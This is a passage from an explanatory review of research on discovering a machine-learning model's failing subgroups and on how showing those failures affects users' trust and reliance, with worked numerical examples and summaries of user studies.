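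The researchers then had four methods describe the failures without seeing these labels, and a language model scored how well the descriptions recovered the known patterns. Average scores ranged from 1.33 to 4.53 (higher is better). On the mathematics exams, the simplest method, which gave GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, scored 4.47, while a method that clusters embeddings scored 2.40. But every mathematics subject counted as a failure pattern, so a method could score well there by listing the subjects. On the health exams, where only two subjects counted, the same two methods scored 3.50 and 2.67.

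A third method showed GPT-4o the right answers as well as the wrong ones. It scored lower than the simplest method in six of seven comparisons, even though the right answers indicate which topics the model handles well. All the models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may write better descriptions. Those descriptions would still need checking, because a description can fit all the wrong answers and many of the right ones too.

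### The test of 180 failure hypotheses

In 2023, Johnson and colleagues tested whether people who look at such groups describe real failures. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photos and chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They used 60 groups in total. For each object, they took the top four groups from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot, and four groups of randomly chosen photos in which the model had missed the object.

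The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups, four from each source, without knowing which source a group came from. For each group they saw 20 photos, with red borders around the misses. They wrote down where they thought the model underperformed, selected the photos that fitted their description and rated how hard the group was to describe. Three people saw each group, and the study produced 180 hypotheses in total.

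To score a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank the other photos of the same object by how well they matched the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that really did match. They then estimated the performance gap:

performance gap = accuracy on typical photos of the object − accuracy on photos that match the hypothesis

Every photo contained the object, so accuracy was the share of photos in which the model found it. The "typical" photos were the 100 that CLIP ranked closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap was at least 20 percentage points. The researchers found at least 15 matching photos for 136 of the hypotheses and left out the other 44.

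| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Standard error, in percentage points | 6.7 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Photos that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Overall, 70 of the 136 hypotheses (51%) were correct. Domino did significantly better than the random errors, but PlaneSpot did not. The three ranked in the same order at every threshold the researchers tried.

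Omitting hypotheses may have inflated PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors. The published figures are consistent with 18 correct hypotheses out of 51 for random errors, 20 out of 41 for PlaneSpot and 32 out of 44 for Domino. Each source began with 60 hypotheses, so the researchers dropped about nine for random errors but 19 for PlaneSpot and 16 for Domino, perhaps because people described the PlaneSpot and Domino groups more narrowly. If all the omitted hypotheses were wrong, the correct shares would be 30%, 33% and 53%, leaving Domino with a clear lead but PlaneSpot almost level with random errors. This is a worst case, because some of the omitted hypotheses were probably right.

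Participants found the groups from both tools easier to describe than the random errors, but being easy to describe did not make a group more likely to be described correctly. Among the tools' groups, the number of photos that fitted a hypothesis was almost uncorrelated with the size of the performance gap (0.08) and with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). Hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses about the tools' groups.

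People also saw different things in the same photos. All three readers gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the tools' 40 groups, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could treat the differing descriptions as hypotheses to test. A user working alone would not see the alternatives.

### Why a tidy group misleads

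Suppose a dataset has 2,000 photos of stop signs, 200 of them taken in snow, and a model finds the sign in 70% of the snowy photos and 70% of all photos. Snow makes no difference to the model's accuracy, but the model still misses 60 signs in snow. An algorithm that looks for groups of similar photos with many errors can gather 20 snowy photos, 18 of which are misses. The group is coherent, because "in snow" describes every photo in it. The model's accuracy on these 20 photos is 10%, so it seems to be 60 points worse in snow than overall, even though the true gap is zero.

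This can't happen in the same way with a rule in a table, because "married, no capital gains or losses" selects every matching row, whether the model was right or wrong about it. The cluster, by contrast, contains only a tenth of the snowy photos, and the algorithm chose them partly because the model got them wrong. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is why coherence did not predict correctness in their study, since the objectives of existing tools favor returning the worst examples of a group even when the model does no worse on the group as a whole.

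A significance test on the cluster would make matters worse, because such a test is valid only if errors played no part in choosing the photos. If someone picked 20 snowy photos at random, the chance of 18 or more misses would be less than one in 20 million, so the result would look like overwhelming evidence of a weakness that does not exist.

### Testing the description on fresh examples

The remedy is to test the description of the cluster instead of the cluster itself. The user writes down the hypothesis, collects new examples that match it without regard to whether the model got them right, and calculates the performance gap on those examples. In the snow example, the model would find the sign in about 28 of 40 new snowy photos, or 70%, and the apparent weakness would disappear.

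A few examples give only an imprecise estimate of accuracy, as with small subgroups in a table. With 15 photos, the fewest that Johnson and colleagues accepted, the 95% interval for an accuracy of about 70% would be roughly 45% to 87%. That is precise enough to show that a supposed gap of 60 points is false, but not to reliably distinguish a gap of 15 points from one of 25.

The way a user finds examples can also affect whether a hypothesis looks correct. CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views highest, and these are often easier for a model. Johnson and colleagues' model found broccoli in 88% of the 100 photos closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photos. Suppose it found broccoli in 60% of the retrieved photos that matched a hypothesis about where it fails. That would be 28 points below its rate on the 100 retrieved photos but 2 points above its rate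 on all the broccoli photos, so the hypothesis would be correct by the first comparison and wrong by the second. The researchers compared retrieved photos with other retrieved photos so that this bias would affect both groups.

They also tried a search that ranks photos by how much better they fit the hypothesis than the plain name of the object. For five trial hypotheses, the model found the object in 47% of the matching photos from the ordinary search and 30% of those from the new search. Both sets of photos fitted the same descriptions, but the model's accuracy differed by 17 points, almost as much as the threshold for a correct hypothesis. Domino still did significantly better than the random errors with each method of checking, but a user testing a single hypothesis would benefit from trying more than one way of finding examples.

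Searching for similar examples can also reinforce a mistaken belief. Most existing tools retrieve the cases closest to those that prompted the hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues propose retrieving cases that could contradict it, such as snowy photos in which the model did find the sign. A user could also look at photos without snow that share other features with the photos where the model missed the sign, such as dim light or a distant sign. If the model misses those signs just as often, snow may not be the cause. The researchers did not test whether such examples help people, but several participants had asked to see the model's results on more photos than the 20 in each group.

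VibE's concept search now makes part of this possible in one tool, and one of the engineers called it good for "quick and dirty checks". But the CLIP model it relies on handles negation and numbers poorly. The engineer who tested the face model found that it did worse on children than on older people, and noticed that many of the badly reconstructed children wore hats or sunglasses. The obvious check would be to search for children without hats, but CLIP handles that kind of search badly. The user would have to pick out those photos by hand or use a tagger that records hats.

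Methods that tag every image avoid the snow problem if the tags are accurate, because they count all the images with a tag. Vague words are still a problem for both approaches. For example, two people testing whether a model misses signs "far away from the camera" may disagree about which photos qualify and reach different results.

### Searching with examples instead of waiting for clusters

Users can also direct the search themselves. In 2018, Chen, Suh and colleagues, in *AnchorViz*, presented a tool for finding a classifier's errors among documents that have no true labels yet. The tool displays each document as a point inside a circle. When the user drags a document to the edge, it becomes an "anchor" for a concept, such as restaurant menus, and documents with similar words move towards it:

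position of a document = Σ (similarity to anchor *k* / sum of similarities to all anchors) × position of anchor *k*

With two anchors, a page that scores 0.6 for "desserts" and 0.2 for "restaurant menus" lies three-quarters of the way from menus to desserts. Colours show the model's predictions, so a page that the model classes as a recipe stands out among the menus. The user opens it and decides whether the model is wrong.

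Chen and colleagues weakened a classifier of cooking web pages by removing 25 of its 37 predictor variables, each a list of related words. It classified all its training pages correctly but only 75.8% of the test pages. Sixteen employees of a software company then had 20 minutes to find a varied set of errors among 3,691 pages, 25.5% of which the model misclassified. The researchers compared the errors the employees found with those found by two standard ways of choosing pages to label. Uncertainty sampling picks the pages with the least certain predictions, and stratified random sampling picks pages from across the range of the model's scores.

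Fifteen of the 16 participants found errors at a higher rate than either method. The difference was largest for feature-blindness errors, which remain even after someone labels the page correctly and retrains the model on it, because the model has no variable that captures what makes the page different. Of the pages that uncertainty sampling chose, 47.8% were errors, but only 8.7% were feature-blindness errors. This is expected because a model that lacks a concept can be confidently wrong.

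The comparison favours the participants because they could read a page before deciding to label it, whereas every page that a sampling method picked counted. The benefit to the model was also less clear. The researchers added each person's pages to the training data, restored the 37 variables and measured accuracy on the test pages. All 16 participants' pages improved the model more than uncertainty sampling did, but only three participants' pages beat random sampling. This test may undervalue what people found, because they could not add variables for the concepts they had discovered. It also didn't measure the benefit of rare finds such as insect recipes, since the test pages included none.

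### Right answers for the wrong reasons

All the methods so far look for errors, so they miss cases where a model gives the right answer for a bad reason. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, planted both kinds of failure in a model that recognises ten species of bird. All its training photos of gila woodpeckers contained a cactus, and no other species' photos did, so the model learned to look for the cactus and failed on some test photos without one. It also learned to recognise hooded mergansers, a kind of duck, by the water around them. The test photos of mergansers showed water too, so this fault caused no errors.

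Eighteen machine-learning practitioners each had an hour with the model and an interface that offered several kinds of explanation. It could highlight the parts of a photo that influenced a prediction, list the visual features the model used for each species, and search for photos with a given feature. Balayn and colleagues gave one point for finding a fault and a suitable way to correct it, and half a point for the fault alone. The average score was 3.5 and the highest was 7, and about two-thirds of the practitioners identified faults. Part of this success came with help, because the researchers raised four specific failures in the second part of each session. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many faults people would have found with only the photos and the error rates.

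People's mistakes are more informative. Most did not think to look for faults behind correct predictions until the researchers prompted them, although some came across one while studying an error. Some assumed that when the model classified a photo correctly, it must have relied on sensible features. Others formed a hypothesis from very few photos, did not check it further and proposed a correction for a fault that wasn't there. One person decided early that the model relied too much on colour, found photos of several species that seemed to confirm this and stopped looking for anything else.

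Participants could have tested such ideas with the interface's search, but only half of them used it. The search let them check whether a feature appeared only in the photos that the model confused. The mergansers and the water always appeared together in the existing photos, so searching those photos would not have been enough. Someone would have had to find photos of mergansers on land.

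## Whether seeing a model's failures changes trust

A tool that reveals a model's failures may help its users by lowering their trust in the model. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) argue that people need calibrated trust, which is high where the model performs well and low where it performs badly. They do not consider higher trust desirable in itself.

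Other researchers worry more about good models going unused. In *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2020) survey 200 papers on using visualization to increase trust, and warn that experts may not rely on a model they don't understand. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) describe lack of trust as a key barrier to adoption in mental health care, but add that trust must be appropriate. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, though this doesn't show whether the models deserved the trust.

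The two views lead to the same recommendation for an accurate model but conflict for a faulty one, and many models are accurate for some groups and faulty for others. In the Census Income example, a user who knew only the overall error rate should come to trust the model less for married people with no capital gains or losses and more for everyone else. If a researcher then asked for a single rating of trust in the model, the rating might not change, even though the user had learned what the tool was meant to teach.

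### Three ways to measure trust

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues adopt a definition common in this field, which treats trust as an attitude. A person who trusts a system expects it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Researchers can ask people about this attitude or infer it from their behavior.

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, participants rated on a six-point scale how much they trusted a model to decide on loans for themselves and for others. They also rated its accuracy, its training data and whether computers can be trusted to make human decisions. The total score therefore mixes opinions about one model with opinions about computers in general.

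A questionnaire can also be unclear about what people are supposed to trust. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tests models that base their answers on named concepts. The researchers' questionnaire didn't separate trust in the concepts from trust in the answer, so they analysed people's decisions instead. More precise questions may not solve this, because when Ventura and colleagues asked separately about trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, participants could hardly tell these apart.

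Trust ratings respond to simple evidence. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), people who saw accuracy figures for two models gave the more accurate one higher trust ratings.

A second method is to count how often people agree with the model, but someone who agrees with a correct prediction might have given the same answer without it. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, therefore proposed a measure that identifies when people follow the model's predictions too closely. Measures of appropriate reliance also include how often people override wrong predictions.

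The third method is to offer people two models and see which they choose. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) used it in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, partly because earlier research had found only a weak correlation between the trust people report and how they behave. Two studies of the same display could therefore reach different conclusions just because they measured trust differently.

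### A loan model that favours men

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* divided 818 people, mostly non-experts, among 11 online surveys. Each person saw seven loan decisions, each with a chart explaining it. The model used five variables from the Census Income data: age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. On test data, it gave loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women. One of the seven examples showed a man and a woman who differed only in sex and received opposite decisions.

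The comprehension score counted correct answers about whether the model would approve the loan, which variable mattered most and which variables pushed the decision towards yes or no. The first six surveys, with 438 people, used the same decisions but a different type of chart in each:

| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP force plot (contributions in a single bar) | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
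| LIME (contributions as separate bars) | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| ELI5 (contributions in a coloured table) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| SHAP waterfall plot (contributions as steps) | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |
| A curve for each variable | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |

Comprehension scores averaged 39.0 with the first four charts, which directly show the size and direction of each variable's effect. They averaged 23.5 with the rules and the curves, from which people had to infer the effects. Part of this gap comes from the choice of questions. As the researchers acknowledge, the curves are designed to show what happens when a variable changes, not which variable matters most.

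Ranking the charts by how much bias people perceived gives the exact reverse of ranking them by how much people trusted the model. Comprehension was less closely related to trust, since people understood LIME best but trusted the model least with the SHAP force plot. Average trust differed by about six points between the two SHAP charts, even though they display the same numbers. With only about 73 people per chart, some of that difference may be chance.

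Across individuals, the correlation between comprehension and trust was −0.28, so differences in comprehension account for about 8% of the variation in trust. The researchers then estimated how much of this link ran through perceived bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 points more perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 points less trust:

0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63

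A comprehension score ten points higher was therefore associated with about six points less trust, by way of perceived bias. After the researchers accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no detectable effect of its own on trust.

A correlation can't show what causes what. People who already distrust algorithms might read the charts more carefully and so understand them better. The researchers therefore ran three experiments, each comparing two groups that saw different versions of a survey. The table gives the differences between the groups in standard deviations:

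| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding printed values to the curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a chart designed to make the bias less noticeable, not more | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

Most of these effects are small. If trust scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.26 would mean that a random person who saw the printed values had about a 57% chance of trusting the model less than a random person who didn't see them. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

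In the second experiment, the researchers retrained the model so that its approval rates were nearly equal for men and women and for older and younger people. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 79.0%, but trust rose. In the third experiment, the model stayed biased and only the chart changed. One version added a curve that appeared when the user pointed at a variable, and the other removed the axes to make the chart simpler. Trust was higher with the added curve, and the difference was almost half as large as the gain from making the model fairer, so a designer could raise trust without fixing the model.

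None of the experiments tested whether better comprehension raises trust in a fair model. The second experiment changed the model, and participants understood both versions about equally well. Some considered the fairer model discriminatory just because its inputs included sex and age, so perceiving bias did not always mean they had read the chart correctly.

Self-interest seems to have mattered more than chart design. Participants trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more when they expected it to give them a loan, or when they agreed that it should refuse them one. That difference is nearly three times the largest effect in the experiments. But it is a correlation, and people who trust a model may be more willing to agree with it.

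All the charts in this study explained single predictions, not subgroup error rates. Participants had to work out from seven decisions that the model favoured men. A subgroup display would show the gap directly, which could lower trust more, but the study didn't test this. People may also recognise unequal approval rates as unfair more easily than unequal error rates.

### Choosing between a fair model and a profitable one

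Gaba and colleagues used displays closer to those of a subgroup tool, showing each model's average results for men and for women. Across three experiments, more than 1,500 people repeatedly chose which of two models should invest money, either for themselves or for a client. One model was fair, earning both sexes the same return, and the other was biased but usually earned more on average. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everyone, while the biased one returned 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%.

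In the first experiment, 1,326 participants chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when they read the returns as text and 34.8% when they saw them as bars. Gaba and colleagues suggest that printed numbers make it easier to work out the difference between men and women, while a chart draws attention to the tallest bar.

The second experiment, with 410 people, tested eight wordings and four bar designs but only two sizes of bias. This time, participants chose the fair model slightly more often with bars (42.7%) than with text (41.0%). Gaba and colleagues say the two experiments can't be compared directly because the second covered only a small part of the range of returns. Even so, a designer can't assume that text will lead people to favour the fairer model.

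A warning had a larger effect. In the third experiment, 209 people saw bar charts, some with a label above one model saying that it was unfair to a specific gender:

| Label | Chose the fair model |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| On the biased model | 54.2% |
| On the fair model, by mistake | 25.4% |

The fair model's bars were equal in every case, so anyone could have checked the label against the chart. If a tool that flags subgroups automatically reports a gap that is only due to chance, its warning could lead users to avoid the better model.

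People's choices between models reflect what they want as well as what they trust. In one comparison from the second experiment, the biased model returned 55% to one sex and 65% to the other, while the fair one returned 50% to both. Everyone would earn more with the biased model, and participants chose the fair one only 25.7% of the time. When the biased model returned 35% and 85%, so that one sex would earn less than with the fair one, participants chose the fair one 58.0% of the time.

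People who invested for themselves were also more likely to choose the fair model when the biased one favoured the other sex. Men chose the fair model 49.6% of the time when the biased one favoured women and 17.3% when it favoured men. Women chose it 68.5% of the time when the biased one favoured men and 26.1% when it favoured women. These participants could see the bias and often chose to profit from it. The money was imaginary, so real investors might choose differently.

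### Doctors and unfamiliar variables

In *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists’ Trust*, Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024) tested a simulated system that predicts bacteremia, the presence of bacteria in the blood. They gave 47 physicians from five Israeli hospitals three patient cases each. One group saw a table of the ten variables that mattered most to the algorithm, many of which doctors don't normally use. The other two groups saw a table of the measurements doctors usually check, with their normal ranges. One of these groups also had to type in the patient's values.

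The physicians agreed with the system about equally often in all three groups. In a questionnaire afterwards, those who had seen the algorithm's variables reported less trust, but the result was borderline (P = .05). Typing in the values made no significant difference to trust.

All the predictions that the physicians saw were accurate, so errors can't explain their loss of trust. Katzburg and colleagues suggest that the variables were confusing and reinforced the impression of a black box. But the table of variables also replaced one that the physicians would have found useful, so they may simply have lost trust because they didn't have the usual measurements. The finding that agreement didn't change is also weak evidence, because each group had only 15 or 16 physicians, and each physician judged just three predictions.

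Familiar information had the opposite effect in Kelly and colleagues' interviews with five psychologists at a Danish online clinic. The psychologists used made-up patients to try out a model that recommends one of four treatments. It showed the probability of each treatment as a shape that was wider when the model was less certain, and listed the reasons for and against each treatment, including scores from questionnaires the clinic already used. In one case, this list drew attention to a patient's own report of a phobia, which several of the psychologists had missed.

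All five psychologists expressed some trust in the model, although the researchers had not told them how accurate it was. One explained, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me." Agreement is reasonable evidence that the model is accurate if the psychologist is usually right, but it can't reveal mistakes that they share.

The psychologists trusted the model to send clear cases on to an interview, but not to reject a patient or make a diagnosis. They wanted it to check for suicide risk, and they were uneasy that it couldn't read what patients had written in their own words. Subgroup tools are meant to encourage this kind of selective trust, but the psychologists based their limits on their knowledge of the work, not on evidence about where the model fails. With accuracy figures for each type of patient, they could have confirmed or corrected those limits.

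### Data scientists who trusted too much

Expertise in machine learning doesn't reliably protect people from trusting a model too much. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, planted faults in the Census Income data and asked 11 data scientists to explore a model trained on it. Each had charts of how the model used its variables, either from SHAP or from a generalized additive model, in which each variable's effect can be drawn as a separate curve.

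For one of the six faults, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the people with high incomes to 38, the average, so the charts showed a sudden jump in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 data scientists questioned the jump. Another said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six faults, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

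The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw scrambled charts that showed the least important variables as the most important, and vice versa. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had noticed something was off, but they rated it about as ready for use as those who saw the correct charts did. Overall, about two-thirds of participants gave ratings above the neutral point. Many relied on intuition or on the charts' existence, and fewer than 6% could accurately say what the scores on any type of chart meant. People who had more machine-learning experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, gave lower ratings.

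Everyone in the 2020 study had charts, so it can't show whether people would have been more careful without them. The experiment in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included a group that worked without explanation tools. Among 119 practitioners, those with static charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without tools, and their answers about the data and the model were 17% less accurate. The researchers think the charts encouraged people to settle for an explanation that seemed good enough.

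The researchers had expected interactive tools to make people think harder, and tested the What-If Tool and a Microsoft dashboard. Using them took more mental effort but did not solve the problem. Participants who gave accurate answers tended to be more sceptical and less confident. A high trust score may therefore mean that people have stopped checking.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

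*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) provides the clearest contrast with the loan study. Its model predicts who will pass the American bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. Its accuracy is 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% it would achieve by predicting that everyone will pass.

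Each of 83 people judged eight candidates after seeing the model's predictions. The first group saw little more than the candidate's profile, the prediction and where the model came from. The second also saw the model's accuracy, and the third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and similar past candidates. All the information was true, but none of it showed how the model made its decisions. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and trusted it more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people raised concerns about race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups.

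Like the loan study, this one showed non-experts a discriminatory model's individual decisions, but extra information raised trust instead of lowering it. The most likely reason is what the displays showed. The loan charts that people understood best stated how much sex affected each decision. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out the importance of each variable. For similar past candidates, they showed the real exam results instead of the model's predictions, so participants couldn't see that the model would have failed every Black man among them. The loan study's third experiment also fits this explanation, because adding curves to a chart that already stated the effect of sex made people perceive less bias.

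Showing users a fault doesn't always lower their trust. The jump at age 38 was visible in Kaur and colleagues' charts, but most of the data scientists accepted it. Most people know that sex shouldn't decide who gets a loan, whereas recognizing the jump as a fault requires them to suspect that the data are wrong. Subgroup error rates may be easier to interpret than either, because an error rate of 25% for one group and 3% for everyone else shows a failure even to users who don't know how the model works. Users still need the comparison, as with the bar exam model, whose 93.7% seems good only to someone who hasn't seen the 94.8%.

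People seem to judge a model by how familiar its reasoning looks when they have no evidence about its performance. That would explain why the physicians trusted accurate predictions less when they saw unfamiliar variables, while the Danish psychologists trusted a model whose accuracy they didn't know. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only plausible.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in how the studies measured trust. The physicians' ratings of trust fell but their agreement with the system did not, and the scrambled charts lowered data scientists' confidence in the model but not their willingness to use it. In both cases, people's stated views of the model changed more than their decisions about it. But both trust and agreement rose in the bar exam study, so this pattern isn't general.

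Telling people about a model's weaknesses may also do less than designers hope. Ventura and colleagues asked 418 people in Britain to judge a model's predictions about 15 skin lesions. They had warned one group that small changes to a photo, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly alter the prediction. The warning affected how well people's trust matched the model's performance in their ratings of individual cases, but not in the overall questionnaire. The match between trust and performance did not steadily improve with practice.

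The set of 15 cases people saw explained much more of the variation in their calibration than the warning did. This could mean people learn more from the errors they see than from being told about them. But part of the difference may come from how Ventura and colleagues measured calibration, which was the distance between a person's ratings and the model's performance on those cases. Someone who always gave a rating of 70 out of 100 would look well calibrated on a set where the model was 70% accurate and badly calibrated on one where it was 50% accurate.

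Seeing a failure can also lower trust in a model where it is accurate. In an exploratory analysis, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* examined cases where the model's final answer was right but some of the displayed concepts were wrong. The results suggest that these errors led people to reject correct answers, and that letting people correct the concepts may reduce the problem. Similarly, users of a subgroup tool who see the income model's errors on the married group might stop trusting its much more accurate predictions for everyone else. To test this, researchers would have to collect separate trust ratings for the two groups.

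## Helping people decide when to rely on a prediction

Doctors and loan officers who receive a model's predictions usually can't change the model, but they can decide whether to follow each prediction. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, define appropriate reliance as following a model where it is probably right and overriding it where it is probably wrong. Users don't know in advance which predictions are wrong. Knowing which subgroups the model does badly on can partly make up for this, but how much it helps also depends on how good the user's own judgement is.

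### What a warning is worth

Suppose a model predicts 80 of 100 cases correctly. It is right in only 15 of the 30 cases in a weak subgroup, and in 65 of the other 70. A user working alone is right 70% of the time on every kind of case.

| What the user does | Right answers from the model | Right answers from the user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model everywhere | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Ignores the model everywhere | 0 | 70 | 70 |
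| Overrides it in the weak subgroup | 65 | 21 | 86 |
| Overrides it in 30 other cases, where it is right in 28 | 52 | 21 | 73 |

The last two users both override 30 predictions, but one gains six right answers and the other loses seven. Counting how often people override a model therefore can't show whether they rely on it well. The change in the total is

number of cases overridden × (user's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them)

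or 30 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 6 for the weak subgroup. Even this user discards 15 correct predictions along with the 15 wrong ones, so a better way of telling them apart could raise the total further.

A description of a failing subgroup helps only if it is true. The user who falls to 73 may have believed a false description. In Johnson and colleagues' study, only about half of the descriptions that people wrote were correct.

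The user also has to do better than the model on the cases described, which a high error rate doesn't guarantee. The income model's worst large group is married people with no capital gains or losses, but it is still right about 75% of them. A loan officer who guesses incomes correctly 70% of the time should follow the model even there. Cases that are hard for a model may also be hard for people. If the user in the example were right about only 45% of the weak subgroup, overriding the model there would lower the total from 80 to 78.5.

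Finally, the user has to recognise whether the case at hand belongs to the subgroup. In the example, each override inside the weak subgroup gains 0.2 correct answers on average, and each override outside it loses about 0.23. Overrides therefore improve accuracy overall only if more than 53% of the cases the user places in the subgroup belong there. Membership is easy to judge for a rule such as "married" and much harder for one such as "sarcastic".

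### Learning where a model fails by using it

Users might learn where a model fails just by working with it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with a factory-line game played by Mechanical Turk workers. An AI system called Marvin classified each object as defective or not. Players could accept its answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that found the right answer but paid nothing. They couldn't judge the objects themselves, because the researchers had generated the rule for defects at random. The only way to earn money was to work out which objects Marvin got wrong.

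For one player, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The player learned to reject small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. After learning to reject those too, the player made a mistake on another red one and only then began treating all small circles alike.

Players scored higher when one description covered all the errors, such as "red squares", than when it took two, such as "red squares or small circles". They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features. As long as Marvin was never wrong outside the failing group, more players made the right choice as the game went on, even if Marvin was sometimes right inside the group. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects in the group and 15% of the others, the share of right choices stayed close to 50%.

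This is discouraging, because real models make errors both inside and outside their weak subgroups, and the difference in error rates is often smaller. The income model, for example, is wrong about 25% of one group and 3% of everyone else. But the payments may have made the task harder. Accepting advice that is right 85% of the time earns only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so players had little reason to accept it even outside the failing group. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to filter out spam, which may have removed people who tried to learn the pattern and failed.

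People who see errors may also just use a model less. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams that an AI system drew for 577 people. Those who saw more errors used the system less, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Using a model less for all kinds of cases is not appropriate reliance. In the 100-case example, a user who overrode 30 predictions at random would average 77 right answers, fewer than if they had always followed the model.

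What people learn can also go out of date. Suppose an update to the model in the example raises its score from 80 to 85, because it is now right in 28 of the 30 weak cases but only 57 of the other 70. A user who keeps overriding it in the old weak subgroup will get 78 right (57 + 21), down from 86 before the update. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues recommend training new versions to avoid errors on cases where users have learned to trust the old one. Developers could also tell users what has changed.

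### Warnings beside the prediction

Cabrera and colleagues tested whether telling people about an AI system's failures works better than leaving them to discover these themselves. They recruited 225 Mechanical Turk workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone, and another saw an AI system's predictions and was told the system was 90% accurate. A third group also saw a warning whenever a case belonged to one of two subgroups on which the system was weak. For hotel reviews, these subgroups were reviews with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. The warning gave the system's accuracy for that type of case or, in the image tasks, how often it confused two classes.

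The AI system was simulated, so the researchers could set its accuracy. Each person saw 30 cases. The system was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, 2 of the 5 from the first weak subgroup and 1 of the 5 from the second, an overall accuracy of 73%.

People who saw the warnings were more accurate than those working alone, by about 14 percentage points on the reviews and 8 on the birds. On the satellite images, where people working alone were right about 90% of the time, the three groups did not differ significantly.

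These gains combine the effect of the warnings with the effect of having predictions at all. To isolate the effect of the warnings, we can compare people who saw predictions with warnings to people who saw predictions without them. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any of the three tasks, but with at most 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

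The warnings did clearly help with two species of woodpecker, which the system identified correctly only one time in five. People who saw its predictions without a warning did significantly worse on these birds than people working alone, and the warning removed this disadvantage. This fits the conditions above, since people could tell the woodpeckers apart better than the system could.

For the hotel reviews, the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy in either weak subgroup. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know what to do once they knew the system was probably wrong. But each review was either real or fake, so participants only had to choose the opposite of the system's answer. That would have been right 60% of the time in one subgroup and 80% in the other, while people working alone averaged 56% across the whole task. Telling participants that the opposite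 answer was usually right might have been more useful than giving them an accuracy figure.

The researchers also think the warnings led people to follow the system more in ordinary cases, perhaps because a system whose errors are confined to known groups seems more reliable elsewhere. On ordinary reviews, people who saw warnings beat those working alone by about 20 points, compared with about 14 for those who saw only predictions. But the difference between the two groups with predictions was not significant, and they gave similar ratings of trust.

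Two of the conditions were easy to meet in this experiment. The warnings were true by design, and each appeared only on cases it applied to, so participants didn't have to recognise a subgroup themselves.

### Lessons before the work begins

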